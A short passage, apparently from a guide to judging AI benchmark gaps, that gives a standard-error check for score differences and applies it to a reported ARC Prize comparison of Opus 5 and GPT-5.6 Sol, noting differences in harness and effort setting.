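5. **Noise.** Compare the gap with the variation between repeated runs. If nobody has published any repeats, the standard error of the gap between scores p₁ and p₂ on n tasks is at most about √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

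The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's 30.2% with Sol's earlier record of 7.8%. ARC Prize scored both models on the semi-private games. The harness was nominally the same, although Claude's interface may have kept reasoning that OpenAI's older one discarded. Sol ran at maximum effort and Opus 5 only at "high", so Opus 5's lead can't be due to a higher effort setting. With 55 games, the standard error is at most about 7 points, which makes the 22-point gap roughly three standard errors. Opus 5 very probably did better than Sol under that test's conditions, but the scores don't show which would do better if both had full memory.
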